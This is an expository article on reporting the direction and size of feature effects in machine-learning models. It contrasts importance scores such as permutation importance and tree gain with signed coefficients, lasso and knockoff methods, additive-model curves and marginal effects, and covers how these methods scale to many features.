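# Reporting the direction and size of feature effects on a model's predictions, and how the methods scale to many features

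## Importance scores and feature effects

A feature effect is the change in a machine-learning model's prediction that goes with a stated change in one of its inputs. It has a direction, up or down, and a size in the units of the prediction. For example, a model of blood pressure might predict 4 mmHg more for every additional ten years of age. An importance score gives less information. It is a number, usually zero or positive, used to rank the inputs by how much the model relies on them. A top score for age does not show whether the model predicts higher or lower pressure for older patients.

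A trained model is a function, f, that takes the values of p features (its input variables, written x1, x2 and so on) and returns a prediction, such as a price, a risk or a probability. The model is trained on n observations, each of which pairs feature values with a known outcome y, the target. In a linear model, f is a weighted sum, and the weight on a feature gives both the direction and the size of its effect. Random forests, which average the output of many decision trees, and neural networks have no such weight for each feature. Importance scores are the common substitute, but medical reviewers still warn about what they leave out. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) lists the direction of the association, the values at which a feature starts to matter, and interactions. In an interaction, the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, as when a drug lowers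 predicted risk in younger patients and raises it in older ones.

A description of f can be local, covering one prediction, or global, covering the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Importance scores are usually global. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes effect methods, which track how the prediction changes with a feature's value, from importance methods, which track the feature's influence on predictive performance.

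The vocabulary is not settled, though. Främling (2023), in *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI*, takes "importance" from decision theory, where it means how far a feature can move the outcome, and contrasts it with "influence", a signed amount relative to a baseline. The paper's example is a student's weighted average grade, in which each course is weighted by its credits and the weights are the same for every student. Whether a course helped or hurt a particular student depends on the baseline, such as the average of the year group. If a course carries a quarter of the total weight and a student scores 60 percent where the group averages 80, its influence is −5 percentage points. For a student who scores 90 percent, the same course has an influence of +2.5.

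### Permutation importance

A popular score that works for any model goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman's 2001 paper on random forests. Take a fitted model and a dataset, and measure the model's error. Then shuffle one feature's column, so that its values no longer sit in the right rows, and measure the error again. The rise in error is the importance of that feature. In symbols, L is the loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction, such as the squared error), E is an average over the data, and xj′ is a value of feature j drawn independently of everything else in the row:

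importance of xj = E[ L(y, f(x with xj′ in place of xj)) ] − E[ L(y, f(x)) ]

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, call this quantity model reliance and prefer to write it as a ratio. A value of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the loss, and a value of 1 means that it doesn't change the loss.

The formula for permutation importance does not distinguish a feature that raises predictions from one that lowers them. Squared error is the same for an overshoot and an undershoot of equal size, and shuffling produces both. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, showed that when features and target are jointly normal, a feature with coefficient α in the linear model has permutation importance 2·α²·Var(xj), where Var is the variance. Coefficients of 3 and −3 therefore get the same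 score. For additive models, in which f is a sum of separate curves fj(xj), they obtained 2·Var(fj(xj)), which depends on how much the curve varies but not on whether it rises, falls or bends back.

Permutation importance, taken as a difference, is negative when scrambling a feature makes the model's predictions more accurate. The minus sign can be misread as the direction of the feature's effect. Fisher and colleagues give the case of a model that treats a feature and the target as positively correlated when the true correlation is negative. The feature's effect in the model is positive, but its importance is negative because scrambling it improves the predictions. Dorador (2025), in *One Permutation Is All You Need*, notes that weak models in general can produce negative scores.

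### Gain in tree models

Decision trees have their own importance score, called gain importance. A tree repeatedly splits the observations by comparing one feature with a threshold, and assigns a value to each final group, or leaf. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each to reduce the error left by the earlier ones. The gain of a split is how much it lowers the training loss, and a feature's gain importance is the sum of the gains over all splits on that feature.

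Zhang, Zhang and Li (2023), in *Unbiased Gradient Boosting Decision Tree with Unbiased Feature Importance*, write out the calculation. For each observation, g is the first derivative of the loss with respect to the current prediction and h is the second derivative. G and H are their sums over a group of observations. A leaf receives the value −G/H, and a split that divides a node into a left and a right group has

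gain = (1/2n) · [ G(left)²/H(left) + G(right)²/H(right) − G(node)²/H(node) ]

The formula in Chen and Guestrin's *XGBoost* (2016), the paper that describes the boosting library of that name, uses the same squared terms and adds two penalty constants.

The leaf values show the direction of a feature's effect, but the gain does not, because it squares the gradient sums. Suppose four observations have current predictions of 0 and the loss is half the squared error, so that g is the prediction minus the target and h is 1. The two observations on the left have the target −1, and the two on the right have the target 1. Then G is 2 on the left, −2 on the right and 0 in the parent node, the leaves receive −1 and 1, and the gain is 1/2. If the targets are swapped, the leaf values swap too. The model then predicts less for high values of the feature instead of more, but the gain is still 1/2.

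Gain is also an unreliable measure of effect size. Zhang and colleagues proved that the estimated gain of a split is never negative, even for a feature unrelated to the target, so gains from noise accumulate. In their simulation, the target was 0.1·x1 plus random noise, with x1 binary, while a six-category feature and a continuous one were irrelevant. Both irrelevant features received more gain than x1 because they offer more places to split. Zhang and colleagues propose a corrected gain that scores each split partly on data held out from training and averages zero for irrelevant features. The corrected gain can be negative for a particular split, which means the split did not generalize to new data, so the sign again reflects accuracy rather than the direction of the feature's effect.

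Importance rankings also depend on which score the software reports. XGBoost's *Python API Reference* offers five importance types, including the number of splits on a feature (the default), the average gain per split and the total gain. A feature used in many splits with small gains can rank high by number of splits but low by average gain. None of the five types has a sign. Linear model coefficients do, but XGBoost's R documentation defines importance for these models as the coefficient's absolute magnitude, which removes the sign. The review *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026) explains to clinicians that split-based scores give only relative contribution, whereas regression coefficients give direction and magnitude, provided that someone also checks their confidence intervals.

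### A model with three features

A small artificial model makes the gap between importance and effect exact, and it is simple enough to test other methods on:

f = 2·x1 + 4·x2² + x1·x3

The three features are independent, and each is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1. Suppose that the target equals f, so that the model makes no errors until someone shuffles a feature. (The ratio form of model reliance would divide by zero here, so the difference form has to do.)

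Swapping x1 for an independent copy x1′ changes the prediction by (x1 − x1′)·(2 + x3). The average square of x1 − x1′ is twice the variance of x1, or 4/3, and the average of (2 + x3)² is 4 + 2/3, or 14/3. Their product, 56/9, is the permutation importance of x1 under squared error. For x2, the change is 4·(x2² − x2′²). Since x2² equals 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise, its variance is 2/9, and the importance of x2 is 16·2·(2/9) = 64/9. For x3, the change is x1·(x3 − x3′), so its importance is (2/3)·(4/3) = 8/9.

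| Feature | Permutation importance | Change in prediction when the feature rises by 1 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 | 64/9 ≈ 7.11 | −4 from −1 to 0, then +4 from 0 to 1 | none overall |
| x1 | 56/9 ≈ 6.22 | 2 + x3, so 1, 2 or 3 | always up |
| x3 | 8/9 ≈ 0.89 | x1, so −1, 0 or 1 | the sign of x1 |

The top-ranked feature has no overall direction, while the second-ranked feature, x1, has a consistent one. If we replace x1 with −x1 throughout f and the target, the direction of x1's effect reverses but all three scores stay the same.

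Averaging signed slopes would not rescue the situation. The slope is the rate at which the prediction changes as one feature changes and the others stay fixed. For x1 and x3 it does not depend on the feature's own value, and in that case the importance splits into two parts:

importance of xj = 2·Var(xj) · [ (average slope)² + variance of the slope ]

The bracket is 4 + 2/3 for x1 and 0 + 2/3 for x3. The average slope of x3 is zero, so its whole score comes from a slope that changes sign from case to case. The two steps of x2 also cancel. A single signed number per feature would therefore describe x1 fairly but make x2 and x3 look as if they had no effect. *φ-Table* (2025), a proposal for summarising models in tables, notes that symmetric responses, thresholds and interactions can make a feature highly important without giving it a stable positive or negative coefficient. Its importance scores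 are averages of absolute Shapley values (signed contributions to single predictions), and taking absolute values discards direction just as squaring does.

### The model, the data and the world

"Blood pressure is important" can mean that a particular fitted model predicts worse without correct readings, that blood pressure carries information about the disease in the population, or that lowering a patient's blood pressure would change the course of the disease. Permutation importance measures the first of these, the fitted model's reliance on a feature. Conclusions about the population or about causes need extra assumptions.

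A model can rely on a feature that has no association with the target. Ewald and colleagues construct a case in which x1 is pure noise, x2 is an exact copy of it, and the model is f = x1 − x2. The two features cancel out, but shuffling x1 breaks the cancellation and raises the expected squared error from 1 to 3, which gives x1 an importance of 2. Ordinary training can also produce such a model. They fitted a linear model with interactions to simulated data containing two irrelevant features, one a near copy of the other, and the fit included the term 0.36·x1 − 0.36·x2. The model explained more than 99 percent of the variance in test data, and permutation importance flagged both features as important.

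Critics of permutation object that shuffling creates rows that never occur in reality, so the score depends on how f behaves on inputs where no one will use it. Fisher and colleagues offer a conditional version, which exchanges values only between observations that agree on all other features, but such matches become rare when the features are continuous or numerous. Dorador argues that ignoring the correlations is correct when the question is how much one specific fitted model relies on a feature. That seems right for that question, since the function x1 − x2 does respond to x1, with a slope of 1, and the score reflects this. But it would be a mistake to conclude from the score that x1 predicts the target.

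Correlation between features can also lower an informative feature's importance score. Gregorutti and colleagues considered two features that each have correlation τ with the target and correlation c with each other, all with variance 1. The importance of each is 2·(τ/(1 + c))². With τ = 0.5, it falls from 0.50 when c is 0 to about 0.15 when c is 0.8, because the best model spreads its weight over both features. Each feature taken alone is still as informative about the target as before. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, the guide to a standard Python library's implementation, shows a random forest for breast cancer diagnosis in which correlation makes every feature look unimportant at first glance. It also warns that a feature with a low score in a bad model could be very important in a good one.

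Other scores describe the data more directly. Leave-one-covariate-out importance retrains the model without the feature and measures the loss in accuracy. For an optimal model, a non-zero value means that the feature adds information beyond all the others. Ewald and colleagues compared this score with permutation importance on a random forest for daily bike rentals (731 days, 12 features), and the two methods ranked the leading features differently. The methods measure different kinds of association, and no single score covers more than one kind. Fisher and colleagues' model class reliance is the range of reliance on a feature across all models of a given type that predict almost as well as a reference model. A wide range means that a feature important in one analyst's model may be dispensable in another's.

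Causal interpretations require the strongest assumptions. To relate permutation importance to the effect of a binary treatment, Fisher and colleagues assumed that treatment is as good as random among people with the same background characteristics, that everyone has some chance of either option, and that f is the true average outcome given treatment and background. Under those conditions, the importance grows with the squared average effect and with the variance of the effect across subgroups. Because the average effect is squared, the importance doesn't show its sign. A treatment that helps some patients and harms others can also be important even if its average effect is zero, much like x3 above.

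From here on, "effect" and "importance" refer to the predictions of a fitted model. We label any claims about the data or about causes.

### What grows with the number of features

A method that works for three features can fail at three thousand because it needs too many model evaluations (runs of the model on one input), its statistical error is larger than the differences it is meant to show, or it produces more results than a person can read. A fast algorithm solves only the first of these problems.

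The permutation importance procedure in scikit-learn's guide makes one reference pass over the n observations, then shuffles each of the p features K times, with a new pass after every shuffle. This takes n·(p·K + 1) model evaluations, so the total grows linearly with p. With 1,000 observations, 100 features and 10 shuffles, it is 1,001,000. Gain needs no extra evaluations because training already produces the numbers. Fisher and colleagues define an estimator that pairs every observation's feature value with every other observation, which takes n·(n − 1) evaluations per feature, or 999,000 in this example. They also define one that exchanges values between two halves of the sample and needs only about n evaluations per feature.

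Averaging over K shuffles reduces random error, but with diminishing returns, because the variance due to shuffling falls as 1/K while the computation grows in proportion to K. Dorador instead proposes a single fixed permutation, which sorts a feature's values and shifts them by half the sample. In the example above, this would cut the count to 101,000 and make the result reproducible. However, the fixed permutation may add bias, and it improves on the average of K random shuffles only when the extra bias is small enough. It also does not reduce the error that comes from having only n observations.

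Scikit-learn's example of a linear model for the progression of diabetes shows how much importance scores can vary from shuffling alone. With 30 shuffles per feature, the top two features are a blood measurement named s5, which scores 0.204 with a standard deviation of 0.050, and body mass index, which scores 0.176 with a standard deviation of 0.048. The gap between the two scores is smaller than either standard deviation. These figures describe one trained model on one validation set. A new sample or a retrained model would add more variation, and every additional feature is another chance for a useless one to rank high by luck.

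Importance scores are the easiest to read because they form one ranked list of p numbers. Reporting direction takes more numbers. In the example with 100 features, one signed effect per feature and observation already makes 100,000 numbers, and 4,950 pairs of features might interact. Any shorter summary has to average over something, and for features like x2 and x3 the average can be zero.

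## Coefficients and curves read directly from linear and additive models

### One coefficient per feature

Written out, the weighted sum of a linear model is

f(x) = b0 + b1·x1 + b2·x2 + … + bp·xp

The coefficient bj is the change in the prediction when xj rises by one unit and the other features stay fixed. Its unit is the unit of the prediction divided by the unit of the feature. If the coefficient of age in a blood pressure model is 0.4 mmHg per year, the model predicts 4 mmHg more for a patient ten years older, at any age and for any values of the other features. The linear coefficient is the standard case of a signed effect because one number holds for every observation. Training produces the coefficient, so it requires no extra model evaluations.

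Raw coefficients are hard to compare across features because they depend on the units. Measuring age in decades instead of years multiplies its coefficient by ten but changes no prediction. Multiplying bj by the standard deviation of the feature and dividing by that of the outcome gives a standardised coefficient, which has no units. Suppose the coefficients for blood pressure are 0.4 mmHg per year of age and 0.3 mmHg per kg of weight, and the standard deviations are 20 mmHg for blood pressure, 15 years for age and 12 kg for weight. The standardised coefficients are then 0.30 for age and 0.18 for weight. *φ-Table* standardises for this reason in its linear surrogate, a simple model fitted to the predictions of a complex one. However, standardised coefficients depend on the sample. If a second study recruits patients of similar ages, so that the standard deviation of age is 5 years and that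 of blood pressure is still 20 mmHg, the same 0.4 mmHg per year becomes 0.10.

Logistic regression, the usual linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, applies the weighted sum to the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are P/(1 − P) for a predicted probability P. One more unit of xj multiplies the odds by e^bj. A coefficient of 0.693 doubles them, but the change in probability depends on the starting point:

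| Probability before | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1/49 | 2/49 | 3.9% | +1.9 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 66.7% | +16.7 |
| 95% | 19 | 38 | 97.4% | +2.4 |

A logistic coefficient bj has a fixed size only on the log-odds scale. On the probability scale, the slope is bj·P·(1 − P), which has the same sign as bj for everyone and is never larger in absolute value than a quarter of the coefficient. Because P depends on all the features, the effect of one feature on the probability varies with the others, even though the model has no interaction term.

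### Correlated features

A linear coefficient describes the fitted model exactly, but it can be a poor guide to the data when features are correlated. Take two standardised features whose correlation with each other is r, and a standardised outcome whose correlations with them are c1 and c2. Least squares, which picks the coefficients with the smallest squared error, gives

b1 = (c1 − r·c2) / (1 − r²)

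b2 = (c2 − r·c1) / (1 − r²)

If c1 rises by a small amount d and c2 falls by d, the numerator of b1 rises by d·(1 + r). Since 1 − r² equals (1 − r)·(1 + r), b1 rises by d/(1 − r), and b2 falls by the same amount. At r = 0.95, each change is 20d. If both correlations rise by d instead, each coefficient rises by only d/(1 + r), which is about half of d at the same r.

That is enough to flip a sign. With r = 0.95, suppose that the coefficients in the population are 0.4 and 0.2 and that the correlations in a sample are off by 0.02:

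| | c1 | c2 | b1 | b2 | b1 + b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Sample | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

One coefficient doubles and the other changes sign, but their sum stays at 0.6, so predictions hardly change when the two features rise and fall together. At this correlation, they do so in nearly all observations. The change in the coefficients is therefore hard to detect from accuracy on test data.

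The factor of 20 applies to a disturbance of a given size, such as one from rounding or a faulty instrument. Sampling noise is less harmful, because features that are nearly the same have nearly the same noise, so opposite-signed errors become rarer as r rises. The standard error of each coefficient therefore grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − r²), which is 3.2 at r = 0.95. In this example, errors of 0.02 in opposite directions are still common, because 0.02 is one standard deviation with about 40 observations.

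The condition that other features stay fixed also becomes unrealistic. Among observations with the same x1, the standard deviation of x2 is only 0.31, so raising x2 alone by one unit moves it more than three standard deviations. The coefficient −0.2 correctly gives the resulting change in the fitted model's prediction, but the data contain almost no such cases.

### More features than observations

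When there are more features (p) than observations (n), least squares has no unique solution. If two feature columns were identical, the coefficients (1, 1) and (3, −1) would give the same predictions, so the data could not determine the sign of the second coefficient. Whenever p exceeds n, some weighted sum of the columns is zero without all the weights being zero, even if no two columns are alike, so different coefficients can still give the same predictions on the data.

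The lasso picks one solution by adding a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, with a weight λ that the analyst chooses:

minimise (1/2n)·Σ (yi − prediction i)² + λ·Σ |bj|

For standardised, uncorrelated features, each least-squares coefficient moves toward zero by λ and stops if it reaches zero. With λ = 0.3, a coefficient of 1.0 becomes 0.7, −0.5 becomes −0.2, and 0.2 becomes 0. The nonzero coefficients have the right sign but are too small in magnitude, and weak effects disappear.

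Coefficient signs are less reliable when features are correlated. Tardivel and Bogdan (2018), in *On the sign recovery by LASSO, thresholded LASSO and thresholded Basis Pursuit*, explain that the lasso can reliably get the sign of every coefficient right, counting zero as a sign, only under the "irrepresentability" condition. To check this condition, one regresses each irrelevant feature on the relevant ones, multiplies each resulting coefficient by the sign of that relevant feature's effect, and adds the products. The absolute value of the sum must not exceed 1. For example, if an irrelevant feature equals 0.6·x1 + 0.6·x2 plus noise, and x1 and x2 both raise the outcome, the sum is 1.2 and the condition fails. If x1 and x2 have opposite effects, the sum is 0 and the condition holds.

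When the condition fails and the noise is symmetric, the probability of recovering all the signs is at most 1/2 for any λ. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) warns that the condition can become restrictive in high dimensions. In an example from Tardivel and Bogdan with 100 observations of 300 independent random features, the lasso could not recover the signs once more than 10 features had an effect. Setting small lasso coefficients to zero afterwards raised the limit to about 25, if the true effects were large enough.

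These failures are mostly false inclusions, meaning irrelevant features with non-zero coefficients. Under a weaker condition, Tardivel and Bogdan prove that the lasso finds the signs of the relevant features with probability approaching 1 as their effects grow, so the remaining errors are false inclusions. *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008) also shows that the estimated coefficients can approach the true ones even when irrepresentability fails. The sign of a large lasso coefficient is therefore more reliable than the list of selected features as a whole.

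#### Intervals from the debiased lasso

Lasso coefficients come without usable confidence intervals, because the penalty biases them and their sampling distribution has no simple form. Javanmard and Montanari proposed a correction in *Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Regression* (2013), and Smith (2026), in *Debiased Estimators in High-Dimensional Regression*, reviews and partly replicates their work. The method fits the lasso, computes the residuals (outcome minus prediction), and adds back the part of each effect that the penalty removed:

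debiased b = lasso b + (1/n)·M·Xᵀ·(y − X·lasso b)

X is the table of feature values. Each row of the matrix M comes from a separate optimisation that isolates one feature from the others while keeping the variance low. For uncorrelated features, M is the identity matrix and the correction reverses the shrinkage, returning 0.7 to 1.0 and 0 to 0.2. The 95 percent interval is the debiased coefficient ± 1.96·s·√(Q/n), where s is the estimated noise level and Q is the feature's diagonal entry in M·(XᵀX/n)·Mᵀ.

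Smith simulated 1,000 observations of 600 features, of which 10 or 30 had an effect. The 95 percent intervals contained the true coefficient in 96 to 97 percent of cases and were about 0.15 wide. When 10 features had coefficients of 0.1, the method detected 77 percent of them and flagged about 5 percent of the other 590, the rate it is designed to allow. That makes about 29 false detections and about 8 true ones, and each false detection gives a direction for a feature that has no effect. Intervals that are correct for individual features can therefore mislead a reader who scans hundreds of them for those that exclude zero.

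The theory requires the number of relevant features to be small compared with √n/log p. Smith also analysed riboflavin (vitamin B2) production in 71 samples with 4,088 gene-expression features. The debiased methods singled out a few genes, but √n/log p is only about 1 for these data, so the theory gives little support to those intervals.

Computation also grows quickly with the number of features. *Inference in High-dimensional Linear Regression* (2021) notes that a common version of the debiased lasso needs an entire p × p matrix even for a single coefficient. For the riboflavin features, that matrix has 16.7 million entries. The results also change if the analyst rescales the features. Debiasing provides confidence intervals but loses the lasso's short list of features, because debiased coefficients are generally nonzero even when the true effect is zero, as *Statistical Inference and Large-scale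 Multiple Testing for High-dimensional Regression Models* (2023) explains.

### Controlling the share of wrong signs

One answer to false detections is to limit their expected share among the reported features, the false discovery rate. Barber and Candès (2016), in *A knockoff filter for high-dimensional selective inference*, argue for a version that counts signs:

directional false discovery rate = average of [ reported features with a wrong sign / all reported features ]

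Reporting either sign for a feature with no effect counts as an error, and the ratio is 0 if the analyst reports nothing. Barber and Candès prefer this measure because few real effects are exactly zero. If nearly every feature has some tiny effect, almost any selection is technically correct, so it is more useful to ask whether the direction of each effect can be determined from the data.

Their method gives every feature a knockoff, an artificial copy that serves as a control. The copy has the same correlations with the other features as the original, but the analyst constructs it without using the outcome. The analyst then fits the lasso to the originals and copies together, starting with a large λ and lowering it. Each feature gets a score W, whose size is the value of λ at which the original or its copy first gets a non-zero coefficient. W is positive if the original enters first and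 negative if the copy does.

For a feature with no effect, both orders are equally likely, so the number of large negative scores estimates how many large positive scores are false. The method reports all features with W ≥ t, where t is the smallest threshold that satisfies

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and q is the tolerated error rate. With q = 0.2, two scores below −t allow 15 reported features, since 3/15 = 0.2. The rule never reports fewer than five features at this level, because even with no negative scores the ratio is 1 divided by the number reported.

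To find the direction of an effect, the method checks whether the outcome is more positively associated with the original or with its copy. Barber and Candès proved that the same threshold also keeps the directional rate below q. Intuitively, a wrong sign is most likely when the effect is zero, and the threshold already allows for that case. The guarantee holds for any true coefficients and correlations, but it assumes a linear model with normal noise and at least twice as many observations as features. For larger p, the analyst picks a shorter list of candidates using part of the data and constructs knockoffs on the rest. The signs then refer to a model containing only these candidates, where a feature may stand in for a correlated one that the first step missed.

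In simulations with 2,000 observations and 2,500 features, the best version of the method had a directional rate of 13 percent for uncorrelated features and 18 percent when neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.75, both under the 20 percent target. Ignoring signs lowered these rates by about 0.2 percentage points, so reversed signs were a small part of the error. The method found 63 percent of the strong effects when features were uncorrelated, but 28 percent when neighbouring features were correlated.

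Barber and Candès then applied the method to cholesterol levels in about 4,700 people from northern Finland, with 328,934 genetic variants as features. They used 1,900 observations to narrow the variants to 26,300 by simple correlation, and then to about 700 with the lasso. They repeated the whole analysis ten times with different random splits, at a target rate of 20 percent. For LDL cholesterol, the method selected 44 variants in 29 regions of the genome at least once, and for HDL cholesterol 13 variants in 10 regions.

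As a check, they looked for each selected variant's region in a much larger study. On average, 33 percent of the LDL selections and 4 percent of the HDL selections had no match. The LDL figure is above the target, although the larger study may have missed some regions. They compared only locations, so the check does not test whether the reported directions were right.

Some investigators want only the features that act in one direction, such as mutations that make HIV more resistant to a drug. Running the usual analysis and then dropping the features with the other sign breaks the guarantee on the share of errors. Suppose 10 of 100 reported features are wrong, and all 10 are among the 20 with a positive sign. Keeping only the positive ones raises the share of errors from 10 to 50 percent. In *Response-guided knockoffs for prespecified directional FDR control in linear models*, Freestone,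 Tarr and colleagues (2026) fix the direction in advance and adjust the selection to it. Their stronger version uses a noisy copy of the outcome to set aside features that seem to point the wrong way. It needs only n > p + 2 instead of n ≥ 2p, and it recovered known resistance mutations better than their simpler version. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists two open problems for knockoffs in general: constructing copies that detect more effects in complex data, and knowing when the guarantee still holds if the model of how the features are distributed is wrong.

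### A curve for each feature

A linear model's prediction can only rise or fall steadily as a feature increases. A least-squares fit to the three-feature example from the previous section, f = 2·x1 + 4·x2² + x1·x3, gives 8/3 + 2·x1. The coefficient of x2 is zero even though x2 strongly affects f, and the fit explains only 40 percent of the variance of f.

A generalised additive model replaces each product bj·xj with a curve:

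f(x) = b0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fp(xp)

The curves are in the units of the prediction, or in log-odds for a yes-or-no outcome. When xj moves from u to v, the prediction changes by fj(v) − fj(u) for every observation, as with a linear coefficient. Unlike a coefficient, a curve can rise over some values of xj and fall over others. The height of a curve has no meaning by itself, because adding a constant to the curve and subtracting it from b0 leaves the predictions unchanged, so software usually centres each curve to average zero. In the example, the best additive fit has a straight line for x1, a U shape for x2 and a flat line for x3, and it explains 93 percent of the variance.

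Additive models differ in how they obtain the curves. Classical versions fit smooth functions with a penalty on bends. Explainable boosting machines add up many small decision trees that each use only one feature, so the trees for a feature sum to one step-shaped curve. Neural additive models give each feature its own small neural network with one input and one output, and train all the networks together. Neural basis models use fewer parameters by training one shared network that produces, say, 100 basic shapes, so each feature needs only 100 weights to mix them.

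Correlation causes the same trouble for curves as for coefficients. If x1 and x2 are nearly equal, adding any curve to f1 and subtracting it from f2 changes the model's predictions little. Two equally accurate models may then show opposite trends for the same feature.

#### Pairs of features

Additive models can include interactions through functions of two features, which a reader can view as heat maps. But the number of pairs, p·(p − 1)/2 for p features, grows from 4,950 for 100 features to 499,500 for 1,000. In *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026) tested neural additive and basis models on a graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. Models with all pairs ran out of memory beyond 100 features. Models without pairs still ran, but slowed down beyond 1,000.

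In the method of Kishimoto and colleagues, the analyst fixes the number of curves and heat maps in advance, and training chooses their inputs. Each curve starts with a weighted mix of all p features, and training gradually concentrates the weight on a single one. With 50 curves, or 50 curves and 50 heat maps, the method stayed fast up to 50,000 features. On classification datasets with 500 to 5,000 features, Kishimoto and colleagues report accuracy equal to or better than that of other additive models. The reader gets at most 100 plots instead of thousands. But a feature left out of every plot has an effect of exactly zero in the model, whatever its role in the data.

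#### Sparse curves

Statisticians have also extended the lasso to additive models, with penalties that set whole curves to zero. *Bayesian Smoothing and Feature Selection using Variational Automatic Relevance Determination* (Liu, Saha and Liang, 2024) goes further by classifying each feature's effect as zero, linear or nonlinear. This suits reports on many features, because a linear effect needs only a coefficient and readers have to study plots only for the nonlinear effects.

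However, *SelectPFN* (2026) notes that sparse additive models cannot detect a feature that matters only through an interaction. The feature x3 in the example is one of these. Its best additive curve is flat, so a sparse method would discard it.

### Additive surrogates for other models

An analyst who wants to keep a random forest or neural network can fit an additive model to its predictions instead of the outcomes. Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025), in *midr*, present an R package of that name which finds the additive function closest to a given model in squared error, with or without pairs. It reports how much the surrogate misses:

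uninterpreted variation ratio = average of (model − surrogate)² / variance of the model's predictions

For the three-feature example, the ratio is 1/15, or about 7 percent, with curves alone and zero once pairs are included. The surrogate made of curves alone shows no effect of x3, so a low ratio for the whole model does not guarantee that every feature's effect is visible.

Asashiba and colleagues tested the package on a neural network with 10 features, using 10 curves and 45 pairs. The ratio was 0.1 percent on the training data and 0.5 percent on new data. They recommend checking the ratio on new data because a surrogate can overfit the predictions it learns from.

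They also trained 50 neural networks on simulated data with two strongly correlated features, where the true function was x1 + x2². The networks' predictions agreed where there were data and diverged elsewhere. The surrogate's curves stayed close to the true ones in every run, because the surrogate only has to match predictions at observed points. For the earlier model f = x1 − x2, where x2 copies x1, predictions on the data are always zero, so the surrogate shows two flat lines. The coefficients are still 1 and −1 because they describe the model's formula, whereas the surrogate describes its behaviour on data like those observed.

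The package needs only one model evaluation per observation, n in total. Solving for the surrogate is the slow part. In the paper's timing tests, each feature and each pair of features used 25 parameters, for a total of 3,400 with 16 features. With 10,000 observations, the fastest algorithm took 18 seconds and the slowest took half an hour. At the same settings, 100 features would need 126,250 parameters with all pairs included, or 2,500 without pairs.

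### Exponents as effects

Some effects are proportional: a 10 percent rise in one quantity changes another by a fixed percentage. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *ECSEL*, build classifiers from signomials, which are sums of terms like this one:

z = α · x1^β1 · x2^β2 · … · xp^βp

The score z then determines the class probabilities. With a single term, multiplying xj by a factor r multiplies z by r^βj. The exponent therefore acts as a coefficient on a percentage scale, where a 1 percent rise in xj changes z by about βj percent. The sign of the exponent gives the direction of the effect when α is positive, and the direction is reversed when α is negative. A lasso-type penalty pushes exponents toward zero, which removes features from the formula.

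Lumadjeng and colleagues applied the method to 12,330 online shopping sessions, 15.5 percent of which ended in a purchase. It learned one term with seven features. The largest exponent, 1.09, is for the value of the visited pages divided by their exit rate (how often visitors leave the site from them). Doubling this feature multiplies the score by 2.1. The exit rate has an exponent of −0.41, so doubling it multiplies the score by 0.75. The classifier found 75.7 percent of the purchases, compared with 66.4 percent for XGBoost, but the classifier did not have the best overall accuracy. On nine of 11 benchmark datasets, Lumadjeng and colleagues report results within one percentage point of the best method.

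The exponents are easy to misread for three reasons. First, the method requires positive inputs, so it shifts and rescales the features, for example to a range from 1 to 10, and "doubling" a feature means doubling its rescaled value. Second, the exit rate is part of the feature with the largest exponent, so changing it also changes that feature, and −0.41 understates its full effect. Third, the shopping score is always positive, so the formula that converts it into a probability never returns less than 50 percent. Lumadjeng and colleagues classify a session as a purchase above 55.9 percent, which works as a cut-off, but a change in the formula's output is not a change in the chance of a purchase.

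With several terms, the percentage effect of a feature is an average of its exponents, weighted by each term's share of the score, so it varies between observations. The method's formula for detecting fraud in 6.3 million simulated money transfers has two terms, with coefficients α = −0.07 and α = 0.09. The indicator for cash withdrawals has a negative exponent in both, −0.14 and −0.06. In the first term this raises the fraud score, because it shrinks a negative quantity, and in the second it lowers the score. The second effect is larger when the second product of powers is more than about 1.8 times the first, which happens when the account balance is high enough. At low balances, withdrawals raise the fraud score even though both exponents are negative, so the exponents' signs alone don't show the direction of the effect.

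## Changing one feature and predicting again: marginal effects and effect curves

Random forests and neural networks have no coefficients that show each feature's effect, but anyone who can run such a model can change one feature of an observation, predict again and compare the two predictions. Methods based on this idea differ in how much they change the feature, which observations they start from and how they average the results.

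### Slopes and steps

Economists and medical statisticians have long reported marginal effects for models such as logistic regression, whose coefficients do not give changes in probability. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, extend the idea to machine learning and compare two definitions. The derivative marginal effect is the slope of f in one feature at an observation x:

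derivative effect of xj at x = ∂f/∂xj

The forward marginal effect is the change in the prediction when the feature moves by a chosen step h and the other features keep their values:

forward effect of xj at x = f(x with xj + h in place of xj) − f(x)

In a linear model with h = 1, the slope and the forward effect both equal the coefficient. Otherwise they can differ widely. In the running example, f = 2·x1 + 4·x2² + x1·x3, the slope in x2 is 8·x2, which is 0 at x2 = 0. A reader who takes the slope as the effect of one more unit expects no change, but the step from 0 to 1 raises the prediction by 4. At x2 = −1 the slope is −8, but the step lowers the prediction by only 4. A forward effect is always the exact change in the prediction for the stated step. Scholbeck and colleagues recommend abandoning derivatives because they can mislead in this way.

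Derivatives are uninformative for tree models. A decision tree predicts a constant within each leaf, so its slope is zero almost everywhere, and the same is true of random forests and boosted trees. Scholbeck and colleagues illustrate this with a tree fitted to a quadratic curve. At x = −2.5 the derivative is zero, but a step of 1 crosses a split and changes the prediction. A step too short to cross a split still gives an effect of zero, so it helps to report the spread of the effects as well as their average.

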